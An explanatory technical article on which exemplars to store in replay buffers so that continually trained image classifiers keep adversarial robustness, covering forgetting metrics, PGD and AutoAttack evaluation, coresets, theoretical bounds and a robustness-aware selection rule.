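# Replay buffers that keep robustness in continual learning: which past examples to store

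## Continual learning, replay buffers and adversarial attacks

Continual learning means training a single model on a sequence of tasks when the data from earlier tasks are no longer fully available. As neural networks learn a new task, they lose most of what they had learned on the old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The most widely used remedy is to keep a small store of past examples, the replay buffer, and mix them into later training. A buffer may hold a few hundred images out of tens of thousands, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to keep. Most research on this choice has aimed at accuracy on ordinary test data. Fewer studies have examined whether the stored examples (the exemplars) also keep a model robust, for instance against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.

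### Forgetting, and two ways to test for it

A network that has learned to tell aeroplanes from cars can forget how when it then trains only on birds and cats. Each update changes the weights to lower the loss on birds and cats, which usually moves them away from the values that suited the first task. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small updates on older tasks would mostly cancel out, but McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that they do not. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts this history and describes a control in which the same network learns both tasks when their data are interleaved. The network therefore has enough capacity for both tasks, and the forgetting comes from the order of the data.

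The usual small benchmark is Split-CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class, and researchers split it into five tasks of two classes each. The difficulty depends on whether the model receives the task label at test time. In the task-incremental setting it does, so it only has to choose between two classes, such as aeroplane and car, or bird and cat. In the class-incremental setting it receives only the image and must choose among all the classes seen so far, including pairs such as car and cat that never appeared in the same task.

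*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) calls the task-incremental setting the easiest. This makes sense because a separate network for each task would solve it with no forgetting. In the class-incremental setting, the model must in effect also work out which task the image came from, which van de Ven and colleagues describe as often the hardest part.

The gap is large in practice. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the five tasks in order with no buffer. It ended at 19.66% accuracy in the class-incremental setting and 66.84% in the task-incremental one. In the class-incremental setting, a model that got the last two classes right and everything else wrong would score about 20%. In the task-incremental setting, each choice is between two classes, so a model that remembered only the last task and guessed on the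 other four would score about 60%.

### Experience replay

Experience replay (ER) is the baseline for most of what follows. At every training step the learner draws one batch from the current task and another from the buffer, and minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \ell_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's weights. Some methods multiply one of the terms by a coefficient. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) used ten current examples and ten exemplars per step, however small the buffer was. A Split-CIFAR-10 task has 10,000 training images, so with equal batches and a buffer of 200, each exemplar is used about fifty times as often as each current image.

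Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether replaying a tiny buffer causes harmful overfitting, the reason earlier researchers had dismissed the method. They used rotated handwritten digits and a buffer of ten exemplars, one per class. Training on the exemplars alone lowered first-task accuracy from 85% to about 40%. Training on the exemplars together with the second task's data gave better first-task accuracy than training on the second task's data alone, at every rotation they tried. The network did memorise the exemplars, with a loss on them of nearly zero. The researchers argue that the second task's data act as a regulariser, which keeps the memorised examples from distorting predictions on other examples. This effect weakens as the tasks grow less alike. When the digits were rotated so far that a 2 resembled a 5, adding the second task's data to the exemplars gave lower first-task accuracy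 than the exemplars alone.

Something still has to fill the buffer, and the standard way is reservoir sampling, which needs no knowledge of how long the stream of data will be. With 200 slots it works like this:

1. Store the first 200 examples.
2. When the n-th example arrives, draw a whole number from 1 to n at random.
3. If the number is 200 or less, put the new example in that slot and discard the old occupant. Otherwise discard the new example.

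The n-th example therefore enters the buffer with probability 200/n. Just before it arrives, each earlier example is in the buffer with probability 200/(n − 1). Any given slot escapes overwriting with probability (n − 1)/n, so each earlier example is still in the buffer afterward with probability 200/n, the same as the new one. After all 50,000 training images of Split-CIFAR-10, each image has a 0.4% chance of being in the buffer, regardless of its position in the sequence. The buffer then holds about 20 images of each class.

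Reservoir sampling is known to leave some classes without exemplars when the buffer is very small. With 85 slots for 85 classes, the average is one exemplar per class, but roughly 37% of the classes will have none at any given moment. Chaudhry and colleagues saw this weakness on a stream of 17 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in the task-incremental setting and with a single pass over the data. At an average of one exemplar per class, reservoir sampling reached 53.1%, while a "ring buffer", which reserves equal space for each class and keeps the latest arrivals, reached 56.2%. Training with no buffer reached 40.6%. At 13 exemplars per class, reservoir sampling did better than the ring buffer, with 68.5% against 64.3%. Joint training, on all the tasks' data at once, reached 68.3%.

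A larger buffer improved reservoir sampling's result by about 15 points. Other storage rules did 3 or 4 points better or worse than reservoir sampling, so random storage is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Repeated runs at the smallest buffer size varied by 2 to 3 points, which means the 3-point differences are close to noise.

The fraction of the data a buffer holds is a poor guide to whether the buffer is big enough. In reinforcement-learning experiments, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports only slight forgetting with a buffer that kept 1 in 200 past experiences. A 200-image buffer on Split-CIFAR-10 keeps nearly the same share, 1 in 250, but the reinforcement-learning buffer held five million items. In Mi and colleagues' experiments, ER with 200 exemplars and ordinary training reached 92.89% in the task-incremental setting but only 48.80% in the class-incremental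 one.

### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i. With T tasks in all, the final average accuracy is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

and the average forgetting is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

In words, forgetting is the drop from the best accuracy a task ever had to the accuracy it has at the end. The last task does not count, since the model has had no chance to forget it. An invented example with three tasks:

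| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95% | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 90% | – |
| After training on task 3 | 50% | 65% | 92% |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (50 + 65 + 92)/3 = 69%. Accuracy on task 1 fell from 95% to 50%, a loss of 45 points, and accuracy on task 2 fell from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 points. Average forgetting is therefore 35 points.

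One needs to measure both average accuracy and forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues describe two models that both average 50% across two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second because it forgot the first, while the other has the reverse scores because it never learned the second. Low forgetting on its own can mislead just as badly, because a model that never learned a task also shows no forgetting on it.

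This matters when the table lists robust accuracies, which are accuracies on attacked images, and the drop is robust forgetting. In experiments by Mi and colleagues, an ER model with 200 exemplars and no training against attacks had class-incremental robust forgetting of only 12.60 points, but its final robust accuracy was 0.27%.

### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model makes a mistake. For images, the usual limit is 8/255 per colour value, which means the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person generally still sees the same picture.

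Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to every colour value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction, typically 2/255, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. As a formula, one step is

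$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size, y the correct label, and Π the pulling back (the "projection"). Suppose a value of 120 in the original image starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing up. It goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and there it stays until the gradient changes sign. PGD-20 repeats the step twenty times.

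Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, where δ is the change to the image and ε is the limit on that change. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In the continual version, the learner attacks the exemplars as well as the current data. The exemplars therefore supply the old classes to the outer problem and also affect the gradients used in the inner search.

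Adversarial training makes a model more robust but lowers its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). When Mi and colleagues trained jointly on all of CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 91.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. Adversarial training gave 79.33% clean accuracy and 50.93% under PGD-20.

TRADES is a variant that makes this price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity: the error rate under attack equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. They construct a toy problem in which the two parts pull against each other completely. The most accurate classifier makes no ordinary errors and fails on every attacked input, while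 a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attacked or not. TRADES accordingly gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, computed here on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean image and its attacked copy. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and Mi and colleagues set it to 6.

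Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that the attack used has missed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD-20. Even with more steps, PGD can miss errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute its failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction in which to change the image and the model looks robust. These failures matter more because most evaluations used only PGD or a weaker related attack.

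AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On the public version of the Mądry network, accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks separately and 44.04% under all four together, compared with a reported 47.04%.

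In Croce and Hein's tests, the robust accuracy reported for TRADES fell modestly, from 56.43% to 53.08%. For a defence by Wang and Zhang, it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Of the 49 non-random models tested, 13 lost more than ten percentage points.

Adversarially trained replay models can have similar accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. In one case in the *Supplementary Materials* to the 2025 version of the paper by Mi and colleagues, a vision transformer with 200 exemplars had 18.05% accuracy under PGD-20 and 17.71% under AutoAttack. But a method that changes the model's outputs or the data used to compute its gradients could weaken PGD without making the model more robust, so the AutoAttack figure is more trustworthy when both are available.

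### Coresets

Much of the work on choosing exemplars borrows the idea of a coreset: a small subset, often with weights, chosen so that training on it approximates training on all the data. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, give the standard formal version. Let X be the full dataset, C the weighted subset, and cost(X, Q) the total loss of a candidate solution Q on X. Then C is an ε-coreset if, for every Q under consideration,

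$$|\mathrm{cost}(X,Q) - \mathrm{cost}(C,Q)| \le \varepsilon\,\mathrm{cost}(X,Q)$$

The definition implies that if ε is below one third, the best solution on the coreset has a loss on the full data of at most 1 + 3ε times the minimum. With ε at 0.1, its loss is at most 30% above the minimum.

Uniform random sampling, which reservoir sampling performs, can fail this test badly. Bachem and colleagues give an example with n − 1 points at 0 and a single point at 1. If the cluster centre is at 0, the point at 1 accounts for all of the clustering cost. A sample that misses this point gives an estimated cost of zero, and a uniform sample of 200 from 50,000 points misses it 99.6% of the time. Bachem and colleagues instead sample points in proportion to a bound on how much each could affect the cost, and give points that are more likely to be picked a smaller weight to keep the estimate unbiased. Coresets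 also suit streams because, as *Introduction to Core-sets* (2020) explains, the union of two coresets is a coreset for the combined data and can be compressed again.

The guarantee holds for problems such as clustering, where one can bound the influence of each point, but deep networks offer no comparable bound. According to the same survey, definitions of the term also vary too much from paper to paper. In *CARES*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) use it loosely to mean a small representative subset. They also define the ideal contents of a replay buffer as the examples whose replay leaves the model with the lowest loss on all tasks so far, after it has trained on the next one.

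Nobody can compute the ideal buffer, because the learner must fill the buffer before the next task arrives, most of the past data are gone by then, and scoring a single candidate buffer would take a whole training run. Every practical rule is a substitute for this ideal, from random storage to the nested ("bilevel") optimisation that some coreset methods attempt.

### What "robust" means for a buffer

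In research on replay buffers, "robust" can refer to different properties. It can mean that the trained model resists attack, which is measured by accuracy under PGD-20 or AutoAttack. It can also mean that the selection rule still produces a useful buffer when some classes are rare or some labels are wrong, which is measured by clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked inputs) after training on such a stream. For language models, it tends to mean that a trained-in behaviour survives later training. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests should still refuse them after someone fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts.

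A buffer that works well for one of these purposes may not work well for another. Mi and colleagues combined adversarial training with two selection rules designed by others for ordinary accuracy, and neither did better than random storage, least of all on attacked images. The ranking of methods can also change with the data stream. When Shanbhag and colleagues tested an earlier selection method called OCS on CIFAR-100, it scored more than six points below uniform sampling with balanced classes and nearly two points above it with imbalanced classes.

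The lone point at 1 in the coreset example suggests why. If it is the only remaining image of a rare class, the buffer has to keep it. If it is an ordinary image with the wrong label, keeping it means training on an error fifty times per pass. If it is a correctly labelled image close to a decision boundary, it may improve clean accuracy but also be the easiest example in the buffer to attack. Refusals present a different problem, because the buffer needs harmful requests paired with refusals, and a representative sample of a model's general training data may contain hardly any.

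## How much robustness a small replay buffer loses

A replay buffer of 200 images recovers a fair part of the accuracy a network would otherwise lose, but much less of its robustness. The most detailed measurements come from Mi and colleagues, who combined existing replay methods with adversarial training before trying any remedy of their own. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on Split-CIFAR-10 for 50 passes over each task. They used the usual attack limit of 8/255 and tested the final model with PGD-20. Each figure below is the mean of three runs.

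### The measurements

With adversarial training, the final average accuracies were:

| | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, PGD-20 | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 19.34% | 15.65% | 65.33% | 27.71% |
| ER, 200 exemplars | 28.18% | 17.86% | 84.49% | 44.30% |
| ER, 5,120 exemplars | 61.88% | 27.28% | 91.24% | 56.59% |
| Joint training | 79.33% | 50.93% | 94.80% | 74.63% |

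In the class-incremental setting, storing 200 exemplars raises robust accuracy from 15.65% to 17.86%, which closes 6% of the 35.28-point gap between training without a buffer and joint training. In the task-incremental setting, it raises robust accuracy from 27.71% to 44.30%, which closes 35% of the 46.92-point gap. Storing 5,120 exemplars, about a tenth of the training set, closes 33% of the gap in the class-incremental setting and 62% in the task-incremental setting.

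Clean accuracy under ordinary training recovers much faster than robustness as the buffer grows. Storing 200 exemplars closes 40% of the class-incremental gap, and storing 5,120 closes 88%, for a final accuracy of 83.34%. A buffer nearly large enough to restore clean accuracy therefore still leaves two thirds of the robustness gap.

The gain of 2.21 points is well outside the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.29 points), but it is still very small. A model would get the no-buffer score of 15.65% if it classified 78% of the last task's attacked images correctly and all other attacked images wrongly. If the model with 200 exemplars did equally well on the last task, its robust accuracy on the first four tasks would average less than 3%.

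The task-incremental figures make ER look more robust than it is, because each task has only two classes. A model that always picks the same class would score 50%, with or without an attack. That is higher than ER's accuracy under attack with 200 exemplars, and within seven points of its accuracy with 5,120. The 200-exemplar model's clean accuracy of 84.49% shows that it retains some information about the old classes, but an attacker can overturn nearly half of its correct answers.

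Going from 200 to 5,120 exemplars raises class-incremental robust accuracy by 9.42 points, or about two points per doubling if each doubling adds the same amount. By this rough measure, a selection rule that adds two points at a fixed buffer size helps about as much as doubling the size of a randomly filled buffer.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more in a continual learner than in a jointly trained model. With 200 exemplars, class-incremental clean accuracy falls from 48.80% to 28.18%, a loss of 20.62 points, compared with 12.48 points for joint training. With 5,120 exemplars, the loss is no smaller, at 21.46 points. Adversarial training raises average forgetting on clean images from 60.00 to 80.58 points with the small buffer and from 15.35 to 37.72 with the large one.

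How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the training recipe. In *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, Kwon and Kim (2023) used the same dataset, network and buffer size as Mi and colleagues, but adversarial training lowered ER's clean accuracy only from 49.50% to 45.52%. Robust accuracy rose from 13.15% to 18.39%, though they tested with a four-step attack so mild that even ordinary ER kept some accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attack, so the difference between the two papers' clean results must come from training. Kwon and Kim trained against four attack steps, while Mi and colleagues used ten. Kwon and Kim may also have mixed clean images with the attacked ones, as they did in a smaller experiment. With DER, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs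 on the exemplars, their clean accuracy fell by 19.40 points, much closer to the losses that Mi and colleagues measured.

How much robustness is lost also depends on the attack limit. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) reports that at typical attack strengths, every method tested, including the one it proposes, lost much of its robustness on a task after only two or three more tasks. Its CIFAR-100 experiments therefore used AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Good retention at 2/255 is weak evidence of good retention at 8/255.

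### When a larger buffer does not help

ER combined with TRADES is the exception to the rule that more exemplars help. When Mi and colleagues enlarged its buffer from 200 to 5,120 exemplars, class-incremental clean accuracy fell from 22.42% to 20.36%, and robust accuracy rose only from 15.72% to 16.30%. They suggest that the harm TRADES does to clean accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra data, but this mostly restates the result.

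In the task-incremental setting, the larger buffer raised clean accuracy from 78.79% to 88.48% and robust accuracy from 51.33% to 64.36%, well above the 56.59% from standard adversarial training. The extra exemplars had preserved the distinctions within each old task, so the network could tell an aeroplane from a car even under attack. In the class-incremental setting, however, its accuracy was 20.36%, about what a model gets by recognising only the last two classes. It still labelled almost all images from old classes as the newest ones.

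Poor tuning may have contributed, since Mi and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to tune each baseline finely. However, the result was similar on CIFAR-100, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes. When the buffer grew from 500 to 2,000 exemplars, the robust accuracy of ER with TRADES barely changed, going from 5.43% to 5.35% in the class-incremental setting and from 26.89% to 26.68% in the task-incremental one.

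The training method can matter more than the buffer size, at least in the task-incremental setting. X-DER, a descendant of DER that also limits how far new data can push down the outputs for old classes, reached 60.83% robust accuracy with 200 exemplars. That is 16.53 points above ER at the same size and more than ER achieved with 5,120. In the class-incremental setting, Mi and colleagues tried ten combinations of replay method and adversarial training with 200 exemplars, and none beat the 17.86% robust accuracy of plain ER with standard adversarial training. DER++, which trains on the stored labels as well as the earlier outputs, reduced robust forgetting from ER's 69.58 points to 35.09, but its robust accuracy was lower, at 14.46%, because it learned the new tasks less well.

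### Attacks on new classes push old classes down

Mi and colleagues propose two mechanisms for these losses. One follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let $h_i$ be the network's raw output for class i, called a logit, and let $f_i$ be the probability that the network computes from it:

$$f_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log f_y$$

Differentiating the loss for an image of class y gives

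$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = f_i \ \text{ for } i \neq y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_y} = f_y - 1$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so training on an image raises the logit of its own class and lowers every other class's logit in proportion to the probability the network gave that class.

In this example with invented numbers, the network learned cars in its first task and is now learning trucks. For a clean photograph of a truck, it gives "car" a probability of 0.05, so the downward push on the car logit is 0.05. An attack can easily make the network mistake a truck for a car. On the attacked photograph, the probability of "car" is 0.50, so the push is ten times as strong. Lowering the car logit is right for this image, but the same weights also produce the car logit for real cars, so the logit falls for them too.

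Training on the exemplars has the opposite effect. An attack on a stored car raises its truck probability, so training lowers the truck logit and raises the car logit. Mi and colleagues accept that adversarial training on the exemplars alone would reduce forgetting, but argue that there are too few of them to offset the new data. Their small number is not a full explanation, because ER draws equal batches from the buffer and the current task. The network likely also memorises the exemplars. Over 50 passes through the 10,000 new images, it sees each of the 200 exemplars about 2,500 times. Once it classifies them confidently even under attack, $f_y$ is close to 1 and their gradients nearly vanish, while the new images continue to change the logits.

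The derivation has a gap, because an attack that lowers the probability of the correct class must raise the total for all the other classes, but not necessarily for the old ones. The attack might make the network classify the truck as a ship, which belongs to the same task. Mi and colleagues say that attacks tend towards old classes, especially early in a new task. This is plausible, since until then the network has been trained to answer only with old classes. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, also observe that attacks on new data often raise the logit of an old class, and that pushing it back down worsens forgetting. They also point out a conflict with distillation, which is meant to keep the old logits unchanged while the loss on attacked new images drives them down.

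Mi and colleagues' direct evidence is a plot of gradient sizes in the final layer of ER with 200 exemplars. Attacked images produced larger gradients than clean ones, for both new and stored data. This is weak support because the plot doesn't show which classes the gradients affect. Attacks are designed to raise the loss, so they should produce larger gradients in joint training too.

With 200 exemplars, adversarial training increased clean forgetting by 20.58 points in the class-incremental setting, where old and new logits compete, but by only 5.23 points in the task-incremental setting, where they do not. We would expect this gap if much of the added forgetting comes from old logits that are too low.

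Kwon and Kim blame the imbalance between many new images and few old ones, and tested the idea without any sequence of tasks. They trained a tiny network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, either with equal numbers in each class or in a ratio of one to nine:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, ordinary training | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| Balanced, adversarial training | 99.2% | 69.6% |
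| Imbalanced, ordinary training | 100.0% | 46.2% |
| Imbalanced, adversarial training | 93.4% | 52.6% |

Imbalance alone did not reduce clean accuracy and adversarial training alone reduced it by 0.8 points, but together they reduced it by 6.6. The gain in robustness also shrank, from 26.0 points to 6.4. Adversarial copies of majority-class points pressed close to the few minority points, and the decision boundary moved into the minority class's region. The toy experiment only partly matches ER, because the toy network trained on far more majority points. ER replays old and new images in equal numbers, but the old ones lack variety.

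### Few exemplars, and attacks that teach the wrong lesson

The other proposed mechanism is overfitting caused by that lack of variety. By the last task, a buffer of 200 images holds about 25 from each old class, compared with the 5,000 per class the network once had. Mi and colleagues argue that the network fits the boundary between old and new classes to these few images. Adversarial training then makes the problem worse, because it uses the network's own gradients to generate the attacks it trains on. If those gradients reflect the quirks of 25 car photographs, the training prepares the network poorly for attacks on other cars.

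As evidence, Mi and colleagues compared the gradients of the ER model with those of a jointly trained robust model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their chart runs from 0.10 to 0.40, and the similarity is higher with 5,120 exemplars than with 200. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The two models' gradients are therefore far more similar than chance would produce, but still far from identical.

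The chart shows that the two models react differently to small changes in an image and that a larger buffer narrows the difference, but it doesn't show that this difference causes the low robustness. The ER model is also much less accurate, and a less accurate model would have different gradients whatever the reason for its errors. Two jointly trained models that started from different random weights would not agree perfectly either, and the chart gives no reference value for them.

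Cho and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. For each old task, they measured how much the gradients and curvature of the network's output had changed since the model finished learning that task. Both had changed considerably in every baseline they tried. Adversarial training normally leaves the loss flat around each image, so small changes to the image have little effect on it, but learning new tasks seems to undo this. Cho and colleagues "hypothesize" that robustness falls because the loss becomes less flat.

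Mi and colleagues use the term "gradient obfuscation" loosely for their second mechanism. They define it as randomness or non-differentiable operations obscuring the gradient, which makes a model look more robust under PGD than it is. But PGD easily breaks the ER model. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, and its results were close to those of PGD-20. In the class-incremental setting, accuracy was 16.94% under AutoAttack and 17.86% under PGD-20. In the task-incremental setting, it was 44.69% and 44.30%. Badly obscured gradients would have produced a much larger gap.

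"Overfitting to the exemplars" would be a better name than "obfuscated gradients", since the problem calls for more or better exemplars rather than a stronger attack. Mi and colleagues' remedy does include a rule for choosing exemplars, as well as a correction to the logits.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Networks can overfit under attack even when they train on a full dataset rather than a small buffer. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on all of CIFAR-10. It classified attacked training images correctly but scored only 47% on attacked test images, about 50 points lower. When they trained on random subsets, they needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy.

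They also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. In their Gaussian model there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*}, \sigma^2 I)$$

The unknown vector θ* is the centre of the positive class, with length √d, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of 1. The noise σ is about $d^{1/4}$ per coordinate, which is much larger. A single coordinate therefore reveals almost nothing, but d of them together reveal a lot. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, with high probability. Against an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε, on the other hand, any learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half if the number of examples n satisfies

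$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where c is a constant. A simple average does succeed once n exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is nearly tight for values of ε up to one quarter.

A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of a new example by the matching coordinate of its estimate of θ* and adds up the products. The true signal contributes about d to this sum. With n training examples, each coordinate of the estimate has an error of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. These errors largely cancel out on an ordinary example, but an attacker who knows the estimate can shift each coordinate of the example by ε in the harmful direction so that they add up, changing the sum by about $\varepsilon d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The signal is larger than this change only if n is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

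The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. In this model, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes the attack completely, and one example is again enough. They write that the Gaussian bound might not apply to real images, because the noise may be smaller or the network's architecture may already contain useful knowledge about images.

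The theorem predicts little about Split-CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, ε is below $\tfrac{1}{4}d^{-1/4} \approx 0.034$, the threshold under which a single example is enough for robust learning too. The theorem gives this absurd result for photographs because the model's units have no counterpart in an image. More importantly, the theorem concerns a learner that has seen only n examples, whereas a replay learner has seen all 50,000 and its weights still hold some of what it learned from them.

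### How much a continual learner must remember

A different theorem does count what a learner carries from one task to the next. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider a learner that meets k tasks in order and may draw unlimited examples from each. Some single rule fits all the tasks perfectly, and the learner must end with an error of at most η on every one. The complexity of the set of possible rules is its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If one data point takes b bits to write down, then for some sets of rules the learner needs at least on the order of

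$$\frac{k\,v\,b}{\eta}$$

bits of memory. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of tasks, however much computation the learner does.

In the proof's hard case, each early task contains only positive examples, at a few positions in its own region, so a learner could answer "positive" everywhere and make no mistakes. The last task then adds negative examples from one of those regions, and the learner now needs the exact positions of the old positives there. The early tasks don't indicate which region this will be, so the learner has to store the positions in all of them or else store a comparably long description of the new negatives.

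A learner needs much less memory if it can revisit the tasks. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence c times and whose memory grows only as $(k/\eta)^{2/c}$, apart from the factor vb and logarithmic terms. For five tasks and an error of 1%, about 25 rounds bring the memory requirement close to that of a single task. The 50 passes in Mi and colleagues' experiments are not rounds in this sense, because the learner completes all 50 on one task before moving to the next and never returns. Chen and colleagues take their result as a sign that replaying old data is a promising approach.

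This theorem does not predict the measured figures either. It is a worst-case result about some set of rules, with an unspecified constant and no attacker, and Chen and colleagues note that such bounds do not always track practical difficulty. Its "memory" also includes the network. A ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights take up about 45 megabytes, while 200 CIFAR-10 images take up 0.6 megabytes. By the theorem's measure, the learner with 200 exemplars has hardly more memory than the learner with none, yet its task-incremental robust accuracy is nearly 17 points higher. Predicting that difference would require knowing how much 200 stored images add to accuracy under attack when the weights have already been trained on the other 39,800 images of the old classes.

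## Storing examples that are hard to attack

If a buffer has room for only 200 images, a selection rule might provide more robustness per stored image. Robustness-aware experience replay (RAER), proposed by Mi and colleagues, stores images that the network still classifies correctly through most of an attack. They usually report it together with logit calibration, a second method that changes the training loss but not which images are stored. Most of their headline gains are therefore for both methods combined, and only their ablations measure the effect of selection alone.

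### Counting the successful steps of an attack

Adversarial training already attacks every image in a batch, here with ten PGD steps. RAER counts the steps at which the network misclassifies the altered image. This count, k, runs from 0 to 10. An image may enter the buffer only if k is below a threshold ρ, which Mi and colleagues set to 5, and the rule draws at random among the images that qualify:

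$$\mathcal{M} \leftarrow \text{RandomSample}\big(\{x \mid k_x < \rho\},\, m\big)$$

Here m is the buffer size. Take a batch of six images from a task with ships and trucks, with invented counts:

| Image | Steps at which the network is wrong | k | Eligible at ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A | none | 0 | yes |
| Ship B | 9, 10 | 2 | yes |
| Truck A | 7 to 10 | 4 | yes |
| Truck B | 6 to 10 | 5 | no |
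| Ship C | 2 to 10 | 9 | no |
| Truck C | 1 to 10 | 10 | no |

The rule gives the first three, including Truck A and Ship A, the same chance of entering the buffer. Setting ρ to 10 would exclude only Truck C, while setting it to 1 would exclude everything except Ship A.

The count adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the image through the network at every step to get a gradient. That pass also produces the logits, so RAER only has to check whether the largest logit belongs to the correct class. In the *Supplementary Materials* timings, one pass over a task took 356 seconds with ER and adversarial training, and 358 seconds with RAER and logit calibration added.

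Mi and colleagues interpret k as a measure of how close an image lies to the decision boundary. They regard images with a high k as outliers, some of which may fall among the images of another class. They expect the rest to represent the class better and to be easier for the network to remember. Many other replay methods instead favour images near the boundary.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of distance. First, it depends on when the network computes it. At the start of a task, the network still assigns new images to old classes, so almost every new image would have a k of 10. Second, the score covers only the classes seen so far. A photograph of a car may be far from every aeroplane but close to the trucks that arrive four tasks later.

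### Logit calibration

The companion method addresses the downward push that attacked new images exert on the logits of old classes. During training, it subtracts a class-specific amount $v_i$ from each logit before computing the probabilities:

$$h^{lc}_i = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images of class i in the buffer and the current task together, and $\alpha_i$ is an extra adjustment. The subtraction is larger for rarer classes. At test time, the network uses its ordinary logits.

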